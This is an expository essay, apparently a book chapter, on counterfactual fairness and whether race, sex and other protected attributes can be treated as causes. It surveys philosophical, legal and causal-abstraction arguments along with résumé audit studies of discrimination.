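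The moon causes tides even though we cannot change it, so our inability to change a person's race does not by itself rule out race as a cause. But the moon is an unusually easy case, because a lighter moon and a more distant one would both pull less on the sea and lower the tides. "If Nora had been white" might mean a different family history or a different rule for classifying the same family, and these could have very different effects on her test score.

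Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour also defend the causal view in their 2014 commentary "Race and Sex Are Causes". Tolbert (2024), in *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, groups them with those who think race can be a cause without being manipulable. Kusner and colleagues cite them to support the related point that unfairness is real because there are plausible causal chains from race to people's outcomes, even if nobody could set the whole chain in motion.

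Kusner and colleagues also suggest reading *A* = 0, an intervention on race, as a "notational shortcut" for several more specific interventions. Each of these may be possible, although nobody could carry out all of them together. In the version of the admissions model that includes preparation, *A* lowers our applicant's decision score by 6 points through her preparation, 4 through other influences on the test, and 3 through the office's deduction. We could then read *A* = 0 as giving her better schooling, correcting the test and dropping the deduction, which together raise her score from 59 to 72. The office could drop the deduction today, but nobody can now change the schooling she had.

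None of these changes would make her a different person, so this reading avoids the argument that race is a necessary property. It also changes the meaning of 72, which becomes the score she would have had without certain disadvantages. That may be a better measure for a fairness test, since her complaint is about the school and the deduction. But someone has to decide which disadvantages to include. If one designer includes inherited wealth and another leaves it out, both will write *A* = 0 but get different scores.

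Some critics argue that because race has many aspects, and no single intervention obviously controls them all, no meaningful aspect of race can be a cause. Silva calls this argument an "old favorite zombie", and he is right that the conclusion doesn't follow. A biased test can lower someone's score even if race has many other aspects. But a critic can draw the weaker conclusion that aspects of race have effects while race as a whole has no single effect. Counterfactual fairness changes *A* as a whole, so its defenders still have to answer this weaker argument.

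### Changing something other than race

Researchers who accept Holland's principle can still study racial inequality by considering changes to something other than race. In *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) examine the coefficient for race in a regression that adjusts for socioeconomic status early in life. They argue that, in some contexts, we can interpret this coefficient as the racial inequality that would remain if the groups had the same distribution of early socioeconomic status.

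Suppose two groups differ by 10 points on a test, and the gap would fall to 4 points if their families had the same distribution of incomes. Under the right conditions, a regression that includes family income will assign 4 points to race. Many researchers would call this the effect of race. VanderWeele and Robinson interpret it only as the gap that would remain after a change in incomes, which a government could at least attempt. But this interpretation describes a gap between groups, so it doesn't show what our applicant would have scored.

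Suk and Lyu look for the components of a group difference that a test writer could address. One of their examples is a 1980s SAT math question about basketball, which about 27 percent more boys than girls answered correctly. They ask how a girl would have done if her exposure to sports had been typical of boys, rather than how she would have done if she had been a boy, a question they consider ambiguous. Another example is a 2019 New York algebra question that students could solve only if they knew how many wheels bicycles and tricycles have. Students who were still learning English might know the algebra but not the words.

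One method splits gender or language status into components, such as exposure to sports, and estimates the effect of changing one of them. A test writer can act on the result by replacing a question about basketball. In the basic model, however, the component always matches the group in the observed data, so every girl has the exposure to sports typical of girls, which leaves out the many girls who play basketball.

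Leavitt takes a different approach, which changes whom a decision-maker encounters and leaves everyone's race as it is. A prosecutor might read the file of a Black arrestee or the file of a different, white arrestee. If *y* is the response of one decision-maker, the effect of race is

*y*(1, *v*) − *y*(0, *v*′)

where 1 and 0 stand for the race of the person in the file, and *v* and *v*′ for the other contents of each file. The researcher can make *v* and *v*′ identical, or let them differ in the way that the two groups typically differ. Leavitt calls the results the all-else-equal effect and the all-else-within-race effect, and the choice matters in practice. Reanalyzing an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, Leavitt found that Hispanic voters favored a Hispanic candidate when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity, but found no such preference when those traits were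 the same.

For our admissions office, the all-else-equal effect is −3 points, because an applicant with *A* = 1 gets 3 points less than another with the same test score. If each file contains its group's average test score, the office gives 47 to the applicant with *A* = 1 and 60 to the other, so the effect is −13. We have seen both numbers before, and neither comparison requires changing anyone's race. But both compare the office's responses to two different people, while a rejected applicant wants to know about her own case.

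The larger number is also hard to interpret. If the office ranked applicants by test score alone and ignored race, the difference between the two average files would still be 10 points. Leavitt considers every version causal, and sending the office a different file changes its answer. But calling the 10 points an effect of race depends on treating typical test scores as part of what race is. Leavitt accepts that choosing an effect means making a claim about what racial categories are.

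### Reasons to withhold judgment

Tolbert thinks the debate has confused the question of whether race is a cause with the question of whether we have good scientific grounds for believing that it is. On the second question, Tolbert argues that causal claims about race always face many hidden sources of confounding, and that we may reasonably withhold judgment on any causal claim that does.

One of Tolbert's reasons is a lack of overlap between racial groups. To estimate a cause's effect while taking account of other characteristics *X*, researchers need people with and without the cause at every value of *X*:

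P(*A* = *a* | *X* = *x*) > 0

This condition is called positivity. If everyone in the poorest part of a city belongs to one race and everyone in the richest part to another, no comparison within a neighborhood can separate race from poverty. Segregation and discrimination produce this pattern, so the effects of race are hardest to estimate where racism is strongest. Tolbert suggests that this is another reason to reduce inequality, since the effects of race would then be easier to study.

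Daniel Malinsky objects that wealth and neighborhood are consequences of a person's race, so a researcher estimating the total effect of race should not hold them fixed. Positivity would then have to hold only for characteristics such as age and gender, on which racial groups overlap widely. Tolbert replies that, on the philosopher Sally Haslanger's account of race, poverty and low status also help create racial groups, so the causal arrows run in both directions. But the poverty that helped form a racial group came before any present-day applicant was born, while an applicant's own income comes after her race, so Malinsky's objection seems to stand.

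A lack of overlap is also a poor reason to doubt that race is a cause. In the American South before the Civil War, enslaved African Americans could not reach privileged positions, so no statistician could have compared them with white people in such positions. The laws that kept them out are much better evidence that race was a cause than a regression would have been.

Tolbert's other reason, about the choice of variables, is more persuasive. Woodward and others give the example of total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. It is the sum of two kinds, LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. The effect of a 20-point rise in a patient's total therefore depends on which kind increased. Woodward recommends choosing variables whose effects remain stable across circumstances, and total cholesterol isn't one of them.

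Race may be too broad a category to have a stable effect. The category "Black" in a study of US incomes includes recent immigrants from Nigeria, many of whom benefited from selective immigration policies, and descendants of people enslaved in the United States, whose families had far less chance to build wealth. Tolbert expects more specific variables, such as ancestry, immigration history and wealth, to have more stable effects. On this view, we could learn the effects of those variables and still not know whether race itself is a cause.

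This is a strong objection to quoting a single counterfactual score, but we can sometimes still draw a conclusion about the decision. Suppose our applicant would have had a decision score of 66 under one reading of *A* = 0 and 72 under another. With a cutoff of 65, the office would have admitted her under both readings. With a cutoff of 70, it would have admitted her under only the second, so it can't say whether its decision was counterfactually fair until it specifies what *A* = 0 means.

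### Does counterfactual fairness need a biological theory of race?

Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that anyone who uses these counterfactuals has already taken a position on what race is, and probably a bad one. They consider three theories:

- **Biological essentialism** divides people into a few races by inherited features such as skin color and hair texture.
- **Racial skepticism** holds that there are no races, because no biological or geographical basis for them has survived scientific scrutiny.
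- **Constructivism** holds that races exist but that history, social forces and political power created them.

Kasirzadeh and Smart then argue by elimination. A skeptic, who thinks there are no races, can't suppose that Nora belonged to a different one. Constructivists, on their account, keep the concept of race to fight injustice, and we arguably can't vary race in this sense separately from that fight. That perhaps leaves only the view that race is a biological attribute. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this view as scientifically outdated and warn that using it could strengthen harmful associations between race and the results of injustice.

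An argument by elimination needs a complete list of options, and they say that theirs is not exhaustive. The step about constructivism is also weak. They describe constructivists as believing that the events and forces that created racial categories could have been very different. If so, some people would have belonged to different races, as the woman with one Black great-grandparent would have if her parents had crossed the border. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* (2022) explicitly defends this position, arguing that on a broad range of constructionist views, we can coherently suppose that a person's race had been different without committing to essentialism or discredited biology.

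The theory that they say is left over is one of the worst fits. If Nora's race is an essential property that she inherited from her parents, then she could not have been white, which returns us to the first step of Marcellesi's reconstruction. Even a skeptic who doubts that races exist can make claims about discrimination, just as people who don't believe in witches can say that a woman would have lived if her neighbors had not taken her for one.

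The elimination therefore fails, but constructivism doesn't necessarily make the counterfactual easy to evaluate. If being white partly consists in a position in society, then supposing that Nora was white means supposing that much else about her life was different too. Some constructivists conclude that nobody can isolate race as a structural causal model requires.

Kasirzadeh and Smart also offer a practical ten-item checklist for anyone who wants to use counterfactuals about social categories. Designers should first say what they take the category to be, why they prefer that view to its rivals, and whom they consulted about it. They should then justify their method of evaluating counterfactuals and check whether another method would give a different answer. They should also explain which alternative situations they count as similar to the actual one, and say whether their criteria for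 comparing them are socially justified. The remaining items cover what is lost when a social category becomes a variable, how the category works in society, and whether the chosen view of it could do harm.

The checklist has no standard for a good answer, so a university could complete all ten items and still use a poor model. But if we had used it, we would have noticed that we have been calculating with *A* in our admissions model without saying whether it stands for ancestry, appearance, how other people classify an applicant, or the box she ticks on the form.

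### Sex, age, disability and religion

The obstacles to manipulating a protected attribute differ greatly from one attribute to another, but statisticians often class all such attributes as impossible to manipulate. Suk and Lyu, for example, include English-learner status with race and gender, although schools teach English in order to change that status.

Disability is often the easiest case. If a driver lost her sight in an accident, we know what it means to suppose that she hadn't, and she would have been the same person. Silva and Fawkes and colleagues disagreed about how to model the scores of the law school applicant with a disability, but none of them doubted that it made sense to ask how she would have done without the disability. A genetic condition that has shaped someone's whole life is a harder case, because less of that life would have stayed the same without it.

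People can also change their religion and remain who they are, but it may be unclear which change we mean. Leavitt discusses a study of the French labor market in which Claire Adida and colleagues used résumés from applicants of Senegalese origin that signaled different religions. The apparently Muslim applicant was less likely to get a positive response. The study isolates religious affiliation, whereas public debate in France usually contrasts Muslims of North African origin with Christians of European origin. "If he had not been Muslim" could mean that an applicant had converted from Islam last year, or that he came from a family with a different language and history.

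Everyone's age changes, though no experimenter can assign it. Suppose a company rejects a 50-year-old applicant, and we ask what it would have done if she had been 30. This could mean that she was born 20 years later and grew up in a different period, or that she applied 20 years earlier with much less experience. These are different questions, but each is clear once stated.

Sex is closer to race, because it shapes how people treat a child from birth, but it raises fewer difficulties about family and place. Brothers and sisters have the same parents and usually grow up at the same address, so we can suppose that a girl had been a boy without changing her ancestors or where her family lives. We can even imagine a fairly definite biological change, since a single gene on the Y chromosome normally starts male development. We would still have to decide how differently her parents and teachers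 would have treated a boy.

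## Does social construction rule out changing race alone?

Holland's objection was about what an experimenter could do to a person. Some constructivists raise a different objection, which would hold even for an experimenter with unlimited powers. They think race is related to names, schools, neighborhoods and jobs in a way similar to how total cholesterol is related to its components. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, HDL and other cholesterol, so no drug could raise the total while leaving every component unchanged. If these constructivists are right, "change a person's race and nothing else" doesn't describe a possible change.

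Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the debate about manipulation has focused on the wrong problem, because people can get around the practical obstacles. In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy put on white makeup to see how New Yorkers would treat him as a white man, and researchers do something similar when they send employers the same résumé under different names. But both methods reduce race to its outward signs. For a constructivist, skin color and names matter only because slavery, segregation and other practices organized people's opportunities around them. These signs also affect how people interpret everything else about a person, so two applicants who differ only in name may not be alike in every other respect that matters.

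A résumé study by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan gives some support to the point about interpretation. Mossé and colleagues report that résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, and that better résumés increased callbacks more for applicants with white-sounding names.

### Causes and constituents

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct the objection at structural causal models. They distinguish causal relations from constitutive ones, in which some features make up a thing. A cause comes before its effect and exists separately from it, as when a thrown rock breaks a window. A constitutive relation holds at a single time. For example, two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom are a water molecule, not a cause of one.

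People confuse causation with constitution because both can explain why something is true. We might say that John is Catholic because his parents raised him that way, which gives a cause, or because he goes to Mass and believes in the resurrection, which describes what his being Catholic consists of.

Suppose a researcher draws a causal graph with separate arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass, belief in papal infallibility and infant baptism. We could then intervene on Sunday Mass so that every Catholic attends a Saturday synagogue service instead. Modularity, the assumption that we can alter one causal mechanism without altering the others, implies that "Catholic" would keep its current meaning and its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject this because the religion itself would have changed.

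Pearl usually answers doubts about modularity by saying that we can imagine intervening on one part of a system even if no tool could do it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that some things become something else when we intervene on them. If we remove a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, we get a hydroxide ion, which we can't assume behaves like water.

They accept that individuals vary. Their example is Clara, a Catholic who rejects Pope Francis and hasn't been to Mass since she was six. Their claim is about the category "Catholic", to which the Pope is central whatever Clara thinks of him.

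### Sex and the choice of department

In the usual graph of the Berkeley case, sex affects admission both directly and through department choice. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this graph treats sex as a self-contained bodily trait that leads an applicant to choose history over math.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex is a social status and that the pattern of department choices is part of it. More men than women apply to math departments, and people associate math with men, so that math is "a male-y thing". If men and women applied to math at equal rates, the meaning of sex would have changed, rather than the same category merely losing one of its effects. They therefore doubt that we can judge Berkeley's actual decisions by asking how its committees would have treated women in such a world.

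They defend this view with an example about earlobes. Suppose an admissions officer rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't the kind of wrong that discrimination law exists to prevent. Now suppose society steered people with attached earlobes away from math and toward the humanities. Rejecting them for their earlobes would then be a more serious wrong, because of social facts like those the Berkeley graph treats as separate effects of sex. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) adds that if discrimination were only an irrational response to a surface trait, researchers would have as much reason to compare Katies with Claires as Gregs with Jamals.

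The earlobe example shows that social facts make some rejections worse than others, but not that those facts are part of what sex or race is. Similarly, lighting a match in a room full of gas is much worse than lighting one outdoors, but the gas isn't part of the match. Someone could hold that sex is a bodily trait, and that acting on it is a special wrong because of how society treats people who have it. This view seems to give people who reject constructivism a way to explain what is distinctive about discrimination, though Kohler-Hausmann sees none.

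Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose constitutive diagrams, which would show the practices, beliefs and social relations that make up a category. We use a causal graph to calculate how changing one variable affects the others, whereas we would use a constitutive diagram to ask how the meaning of the category would change if one of its constituents did. People could then debate which decisions are fair, given what the category is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't work out a diagram for sex or give rules for calculating with one, so a university couldn't yet use one to audit its admissions. It could use one to state what it considers sex to be before measuring effects.

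If the constructivists are right, their argument mainly undermines the division between direct and indirect effects. Of our applicant's 13-point disadvantage, 3 points came from the office's deduction, 6 from her preparation and 4 from other influences on the test. If weaker preparation is part of what it means to have *A* = 1, then an office that ranks people by preparation is already acting on *A*. We could no longer attribute the 3 points to *A* itself and the other 10 to something else. The argument is less of a problem for the total of 13, because we calculated it by letting all these things change together. Kohler-Hausmann similarly argues that, in law, we can't separate disparate treatment from disparate impact by saying that race causes one, while something merely correlated with race causes the other.

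### Changing one thing at a time

In *Bostock*, the U.S. Supreme Court said the but-for test means to "change one thing at a time", and noted that an outcome can have several but-for causes. If two cars collide after one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn, both mistakes may be but-for causes of the collision. So an employer can't escape liability by pointing to another reason for a firing if the employee's sex also made a difference. For the sake of argument, the majority took "sex" to mean only the biological distinction between male and female.

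In *The Causation Canon*, Sperino (2023) finds that the Supreme Court now assumes that any causal language in a statute requires but-for causation. She shows that this rule of interpretation didn't exist until 2013 and wasn't certain until 2020, although the Court calls the principle ancient.

Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman (2020), in *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*, argue that nobody can follow the instruction to change one thing. They discuss an example that a lawyer for the employees gave the Court, in which two employees each announce that they married a man named Bill last weekend. The employer fires the man and gives the woman a few days off to celebrate. The two differ in more than their sex, because marrying Bill meets people's expectations of a woman but defies their expectations of a man.

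If we change the fired man's sex and leave him married to Bill, we also change whether he conforms to those expectations. To keep him nonconforming, as Justice Alito did, we have to change the spouse's sex as well. The majority and Alito each changed two things but described this as changing one.

Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann find the same difficulty with religion. Suppose an employer bans all religious symbols at work and fires a Christian for wearing a cross. If we change her religion to Islam but keep the cross, she is no longer displaying her faith, so she keeps her job, and religion made the difference. If we instead keep her observance, she wears a headscarf and loses her job anyway, so religion made no difference. Neither answer settles whether employees should be free to wear religious symbols at work.

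They recommend a different use of the but-for test. Courts would first decide whether the employer's policy was discriminatory, and then ask whether the employee would have lost her job without it. Injury law already works in this order. It first establishes what the defendant should have done, and then asks whether doing it would have prevented the injury. Suppose a drug company fails to make its bottles childproof, and a child throws one and injures another child. There would have been no injury if the company had made no bottles, but its duty was only to make them childproof. A childproof bottle would have caused the same injury, so the company isn't liable.

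These arguments may affect many cases. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann predict in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that experts in causal inference will testify in particular cases and also help define what discrimination law prohibits.

### The argument and its premises

Mossé and colleagues set out the objection as a short argument, and they identify a further assumption behind it. With that assumption included and one step spelled out, the argument runs:

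1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if her race causes others to treat her worse.
2. Race can be a cause in a structural causal model only if we can change it separately from the model's other variables.
3. A model of discrimination must contain race alongside features such as names, schools and jobs.
4. Those features partly make up race.
5. We can't change a thing separately from the features that partly make it up.

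It follows that structural causal models can't represent racial discrimination. "Separately" in premise 2 allows a change in race to affect the other variables but rules out cases where changing race already means changing them.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept the conclusion and give up premise 1, because they think claims of discrimination describe a constitutive relation and not an effect of someone's race. Others give up premise 1 to keep causal models. James Greiner and Donald Rubin replace race with a decision-maker's perception of it. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow treat race as a "bundle of sticks" and study the effects of particular elements.

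Naftali Weinberger denies premise 4, at least for names, which he regards as signals of race rather than parts of it. "Thin" constructionists deny premise 4 more broadly. They agree that society created racial categories but think that only appearance and ancestry determine a person's race. "Thick" constructionists think that social facts, such as a person's position in housing and employment, also determine it. Mossé and colleagues think the thin view has trouble accounting for people who pass as members of another race, or whose race changes when they move to another country.

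Premise 5 also looks too strong. Nobody can change a patient's total cholesterol without changing the LDL or the HDL, but a doctor could change the total by changing only the HDL. Likewise, if race consists of ancestry, appearance, name and schooling, it could change through ancestry and appearance while the name stayed the same. Constructivists can reply that "Jamal" would mean something different on a white applicant's résumé. It probably would, but a structural equation can let the effect of a name depend on race.

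A change of meaning is a bigger problem when it alters the equations. One woman's application to a math department doesn't change what people think of math, but if equal numbers of men and women applied for many years, that might. The objection is therefore stronger against questions about a whole society than against questions about one applicant.

Mossé and colleagues would not accept this as a full answer. They argue that letting the variables interact presupposes that an intervention on race has a definite meaning, when it has none until we say which of race's constituents change. Their own reply starts from this ambiguity.

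### Causal abstraction

Mossé and colleagues deny premise 3. They put race in one causal model and its constituents in another, and state how the two models relate.

They explain the idea with a bird that someone has trained to peck at anything red. A low-level model contains the exact shade of an object and whether the bird pecks. A high-level model contains only the color and whether the bird pecks. An alignment is a function that assigns a high-level value to each low-level value:

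| Shade (low level) | Color (high level) | Does the bird peck? |
|---|---|---|
| Crimson | Red | Yes |
| Scarlet | Red | Yes |
| Cyan | Blue | No |
| Turquoise | Blue | No |

An alignment is causally consistent if we get the same result whichever model we intervene in. Suppose we repaint a crimson object cyan. The low-level model predicts that the bird will stop pecking. Translated into colors, the change is from red to blue, and the high-level model also predicts that the bird will stop. If the models agree in this way for every change of shade, the high-level model is an abstraction of the low-level one.

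Suppose instead that the bird had learned to peck only at scarlet. Repainting a scarlet object cyan would stop the bird from pecking at it, while repainting a crimson object cyan would make no difference. Changing red to blue would then have no single effect, so the alignment would not be causally consistent.

No one could turn a red object blue and leave it crimson, so a model that included both shade and color would violate modularity. Putting them in separate models avoids the problem, because modularity has to hold only within each model, and it is still true that the bird pecks at the object because it is red.

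For race, the low-level model contains features such as appearance, ancestry, name, education and family history. An alignment based on a constructionist theory assigns a race to each combination of these features. Intervening on someone's race means changing her low-level features so that the alignment assigns her a different race.

A résumé study needs a second alignment, which keeps only the features that appear on the résumé. Many different people could have sent the same résumé. Mossé and colleagues consider everyone who could have sent the version with the name Greg, and call the most common race in that set race₁. They do the same for the version with the name Jamal and call the result race₂. If both alignments are causally consistent, then

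P(callback | do(race₁)) − P(callback | do(race₂)) = P(callback | do(résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(résumé₂))

The study would then measure an effect of race by changing a name, even though the name is part of race. The equation depends on consistency, an assumption that Mossé and colleagues state but don't claim to have established.

Kohler-Hausmann warns that an experiment could change what it studies. If researchers flooded a city with résumés from applicants named Jamal, employers might come to see the name differently. Mossé and colleagues answer that an alignment can depend on how common each feature is. They compare this dependence to a computer's virtual memory, which is an abstraction of its physical memory even though their correspondence changes as the physical memory fills. Researchers can usually ignore the problem in a small study, but not when they study a sweeping new policy.

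### When two changes of race have different effects

People have far more features than a color has shades, and employers may respond to some more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employers call back 20 percent of applicants whose résumés have the name Greg and a degree from Harvard. Changing the name to Jamal lowers the rate to 17 percent. Keeping the name Greg but changing the university to Howard, a historically Black university, lowers it to 11 percent. Suppose also that, under our alignment, either change turns a white applicant's résumé into a Black applicant's.

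The high-level model contains one change, from white to Black, which must have a single effect. But the effect is 3 points with the new name and 9 with the new university, so the alignment isn't causally consistent.

Mossé and colleagues allow a weaker standard. An alignment is approximately consistent if the average of the low-level effects is very close to almost all of the individual effects. Here the average is 6 points, and each effect differs from it by 3 points. The alignment would pass if we tolerated errors of up to 3 points, but fail if we tolerated only 1 point. Mossé and colleagues give no threshold and say that how much consistency is enough is partly a normative question.

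Approximate consistency is useful when the effects are close together. If ten ways of changing race each lowered callbacks by between 5.5 and 6.5 points, we could report an effect of 6 points without saying which features had changed. But if changing the name lowered callbacks by 3 points and changing the university lowered them by 9, the average with equal weights would still be 6, which is twice the first effect and only two thirds of the second. The average also depends on the weights, so if four fifths of the relevant changes were to the name, it would be 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.2 points.

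We could restore exact consistency by splitting the high-level category in two, so that a Black-sounding name and a degree from a historically Black university count as different values. Each would have a definite effect, but there would no longer be a single effect of race. Or we could leave universities out of the alignment and count only names. The effect of race would then be 3 points, and the larger drop would count as an effect of education.

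Part of the 9-point drop might reflect Harvard's prestige rather than race. A thick constructionist would answer that the prestige of American universities has a racial history too. The choice of alignment affects the size of the effect of race, but both changes reduced callbacks, so we would find an effect under any of these alignments.

### Who chooses the alignment?

Mossé and colleagues consider it largely an empirical question whether race explains outcomes well enough to count as a cause. They accept that someone must also decide which features make up race and which comparisons matter morally, but they leave those decisions to others.

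One of their examples is an audit in which a man and a woman attend the same job interviews, both wearing skirts and makeup. In a single causal model, holding clothing fixed implies that clothing isn't part of gender, which is an odd assumption if the auditor chose the clothes because of gendered standards of dress. With two models, she can count clothing as part of gender and still hold it fixed to test whether employers treat men who defy those standards as well as women who follow them. Finding no difference wouldn't clear the employers, because other comparisons may matter too.

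They also apply the framework to *Bostock*. One alignment has two values, man and woman, and ignores whom a person is attracted to. Another has four, because it divides men and women into those who conform to their gender's norms and those who don't. Under the four-valued alignment, a gay man and a straight man differ in gender, so firing only the gay man treats them differently because of gender.

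Mossé and colleagues suggest that consistency can help us choose between alignments. If an employer keeps straight men and fires gay men, an alignment that puts them all in one category groups people he treats very differently. A judge could use this evidence about the employer whatever her values, but it can't show what gender consists of. If the employer also fired men with large feet, dividing men by shoe size would improve consistency in the same way, and nobody would conclude that shoe size is part of gender. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann's main point therefore still holds, since a court needs some other reason to count attraction to men, but not shoe size, as part of gender.

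An explicit alignment does let others challenge the choice. This matters because a company that audits itself could leave out the features it responds to most strongly, just as a lender could label a convenient path admissible. In the résumé example, leaving out universities reduces the largest measured effect from 9 points to 3.

### Is a constitutive explanation a rival to a causal one?

Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a thick ethical concept, a term from the philosopher Bernard Williams for concepts that describe and judge at once, such as cowardice. On this account, an action is discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. Résumé studies can still provide evidence of discrimination because most people believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response, whatever their race, and not because the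 studies isolate the effect of race.

Dembroff and colleagues illustrate the kind of explanation they mean with the example of Oona, whom Gideon won't let watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child". Social expectations about what children should watch, rather than her age alone, explain his decision.

Mossé and colleagues distinguish two causal questions in this example. One is whether Gideon would have let Oona watch if she had been an adult, and the other is whether he would have let her watch if the norms about children had been different. For the first, we keep the alignment and change Oona's features until she counts as an adult. For the second, we change the alignment itself, so that supervision by adults is no longer part of what childhood is. Mossé and colleagues then define attribute discrimination as cases where a person would have been treated better if her race had been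 different, and norm discrimination as cases where she would have been treated better if what constitutes race had been different. *Caused by Race or Caused by Racism?* draws a related contrast between statistical models of the effects of race and sociological accounts of the effects of racism.

Norm discrimination can occur without attribute discrimination. Dembroff and colleagues imagine an employer who fires both men and women for being emotive, sensitive and caring, because he looks down on qualities he considers effeminate. He would still fire an employee if we changed the employee's sex, so a test for attribute discrimination detects nothing. But he would presumably not have objected to these qualities if nobody had regarded them as feminine, so this is norm discrimination.

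Mossé and colleagues seem right that the constitutive explanation is compatible with a causal one here. If contempt for feminine qualities led the employer to fire people, it was a cause of the firings. Dembroff and colleagues use causal language themselves when they write that a social explanation "identifies the cause of the event" in social meanings and norms.

But Kohler-Hausmann also wants to know what makes a firing discriminatory rather than merely foolish, and no causal account explains that. In one of her examples, a spoon strikes a wine glass and the glass breaks. We can explain the break by the strike, and we can also explain what the glass's fragility consists of, without the two explanations competing. Similarly, a court can find out what led an employer to fire a worker and separately decide whether firing her for that reason was discrimination.

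Norm discrimination is much harder to measure than attribute discrimination. A researcher can send out résumés under different names, but can't collect data from a society in which race or sex has a different meaning. Our admissions model can't measure it either, because its equations describe a society in which *A* = 1 carries a disadvantage. Our applicant's 72 is the score she would have had with *A* = 0 in that society. If *A* had carried no disadvantage for anyone, she might also have had 72. But the average score of 60 among people with *A* = 0 may partly depend on advantages that they have at other people's expense, such as places at better schools, and the equations don't show what that average would be without those advantages.

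## Is changing the perceived attribute enough?

It is fairly easy to change what an employer believes about an applicant's race, but nobody can change her race and leave the rest of her life as it was. In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed that researchers studying discrimination treat the decision-maker's belief about race as the cause. The decision-maker then receives the treatment instead of the applicant, and the effect starts when the decision-maker first perceives the applicant's race.

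This answers Holland's objection, because an admissions officer remains the same person whatever race she believes an applicant is. It also settles which facts stay fixed, since nothing that happened before she opened the file can depend on what she believes when she reads it. In our admissions model, changing the office's belief would remove only its 3-point deduction, because the applicant had already lost the other 10 points when she took the test.

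### Résumé experiments

The best-known experiment of this kind changed only the names on job applications. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They usually sent each employer two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington.

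They chose the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each one. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not perceive them as African-American names, even though both were much more common among African-Americans.

Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with White names and 6.45 percent of those with African-American names. The gap was as large as the effect of eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for White names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for African-American names, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

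Bertrand and Mullainathan list several weaknesses in their study. They measured callbacks rather than job offers or wages, some employers may not have noticed the names, and many African-Americans do not have distinctive names. Employers might also have reacted to the social class that a name suggests. However, they found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the average education of mothers who gave their children that name. If employers mainly took African-American names as a sign of poverty, a better address should also have helped applicants with those names more than it helped the others, but it did not.

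Kline, Rose and Walters ran a much larger successor study, published in 2022 as *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a response within 30 days by 2.1 percentage points, or 9 percent of the response rate for those names. The gap varied greatly between companies, and the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the lost responses. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method expected to produce at most about one false identification among them.

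These are strong results about employers, but we can learn little from them about any one applicant. About 77 percent of the applications with Black names got no response. Given the overall gap of 2.1 points, at least 2.1 of those 77, or about 3 in every 100 rejections, would have got a response under a white name. The true number could be higher if a white name would have hurt some of the other applicants. The experiment can't show which rejections these were, for the same reason that no experiment can show how our applicant's two test scores are related.

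### What does changing a name change?

Researchers disagree about why we can learn anything about race by replacing a name. Greiner and Rubin argue that it works because it changes the employer's perception, which gives the experiment a definite treatment and makes it clear who received it. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) objects that their account makes too much depend on who perceived what and when. We don't need to know how many people sat on a hiring committee to conclude that the company treated Lakisha worse than Emily.

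Perceived race also can't replace race throughout a causal model. Suppose race affects hiring both directly and through qualifications, because past discrimination kept some applicants out of good schools. The current employer's perception may explain the direct effect, but it can't explain why an applicant went to a worse school ten years ago. An account based on this employer's perception therefore misses any earlier discrimination that affected the application.

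Maya Sen and Omar Wasow instead describe race as a "bundle of sticks", a collection of elements such as skin color, name and neighborhood. Researchers can change some of these elements, though not the whole bundle. This allows a wider range of studies, because an element could affect someone's life long before she applies for a job. If we count neighborhood as an element, for example, studying a program that helps families move could reveal part of what our applicant lost at school.

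Changing one element at a time can miss discrimination that depends on several. Suppose an employer rejects anyone with a Black-sounding name or an address in a mostly Black neighborhood. An applicant with both would still be rejected if we changed only her name or only her address. We would have to change both to see that they caused her rejection.

Weinberger adds that the bundle account doesn't explain why Bertrand and Mullainathan chose the names they did. Replacing Emily with Claire would also change a name, but we would learn nothing about race from it. The experiment works because employers treat certain names as signals of race.

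On Weinberger's own account, a researcher tests the effect of a category, such as race, by changing a signal of it. The researcher sets the signal to the value it would have if the person belonged to the other category, while the person's actual category stays the same. We could test in the same way whether authenticity affects the price of paintings. We can't turn a forgery into an original, but we can list an original as a forgery and see how much less buyers offer. Buyers care whether the painting is authentic, and the label affects their offers only because they normally trust it.

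This explains why different signals can test for the same discrimination. It also applies to a study of traffic stops in which nobody changed a signal. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared the races of drivers stopped by police during the day and at night. They assumed that officers can't see a driver's race in the dark. If Black drivers made up a larger share of stops during the day, that would suggest officers were using race when they could see it.

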